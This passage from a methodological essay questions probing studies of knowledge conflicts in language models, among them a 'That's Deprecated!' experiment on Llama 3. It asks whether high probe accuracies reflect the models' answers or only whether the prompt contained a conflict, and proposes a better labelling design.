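A high AUC should also be compared with the AUCs of untrained predictors. Yen had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct split biographies containing an altered year into separate claims, and applied a probe trained on conflicts between documents and memory. The probe distinguished claims that restored the original year from those that copied the altered one with an AUC of 0.98 at the model's last layer. On the same claims, randomly chosen directions in the model's internal activity typically had AUCs between 0.09 and 0.91. After correction for testing many layers, the probe beat random directions only at the last layer, and only for some ways of drawing them. The prompt had invited the model to correct errors, so restoring the year complied with the prompt and did not count as an override.

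### Would the labels of a real probe pass?

In *That's Deprecated!*, Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025) built a predictor for conflicts in code generation. They asked three Llama 3 models (1, 3 and 8 billion parameters) to write Python programs and noted which functions and operators each program used. They then repeated the task with a conflicting statement, for example that one of those functions "has been deprecated and removed". If the new program still contained the function, they classed the program as relying on the model's learned knowledge.

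The models mostly kept using a function after being told it was gone. The 8B model did so in 83% of programs.

For the predictor, Bae and colleagues fit a logistic regression to internal activity at the first generated token, training on 80% of the examples and testing on the other 20%. On code, accuracy reached 100% in all three models. When they instead trained the predictor on questions about capitals and Olympic winners and tested it on code, accuracy was about 50% at most layers and peaked at 80.65% at layer 20 of the 8B model.

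That peak is the best of 76 results, one for each layer of each model. Layers 19 and 21 give it some support, at 63% and 73%, but layer 22 fell to 50%, and one layer of the 3B model scored 28%, far below chance. Yen's random directions scored above and below chance in much the same way, so the peak needs to be compared with random directions before it can show that the models represent conflict in general.

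It's also unclear whether the labels describe the models' answers at all. Bae and colleagues write that the probe detects which kind of knowledge a response relies on. But their code dataset has 234 conflicting statements and 234 true ones, and many of the transfer results are exactly 50.00%, the score a probe would get there by always giving the same verdict. In the question data, about 67% of the statements are conflicting, and the probe's accuracy at the first layer is 66% to 67% in every model, even though the answers varied much more between models. These figures suggest that the labels mark whether the prompt contained a conflict. If so, a probe could reach 100% on code by recognizing false statements, without any information about what the model would do next.

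If the labels do mark individual answers, a predictor could use how well known a fact is as a shortcut. With the plainest conflicting statement, the 8B model kept its original answer for 99% of the questions about capitals and 9% of those about Olympic winners. Excluding responses that matched neither answer, a predictor that identified only the topic would be right about 95% of the time.

These aren't override labels, because a claim that Python has removed a function is closer to a dubious document than to an instruction, although one version asked the model to imagine a language without the function. The study had no separate comprehension check. The 8B model avoided "removed" operators less often than "removed" functions (11% against 17%), but this is hard to interpret as a dose effect. Bae and colleagues point out that Python is unlikely to drop an operator, and programs may also be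 harder to write without one.

The design could be adapted to produce labels worth testing. A researcher could sample many programs for each task and measure prior strength by how often the model uses a given function. The researcher would then forbid calling that function in the prompt, and separately ask whether a supplied program obeys the rule. Forbidding a function that the model seldom uses for the task would serve as a neutral control, if the task is about equally easy without it. The label should depend on whether the finished program calls the function, since the function's name might appear only in a comment.
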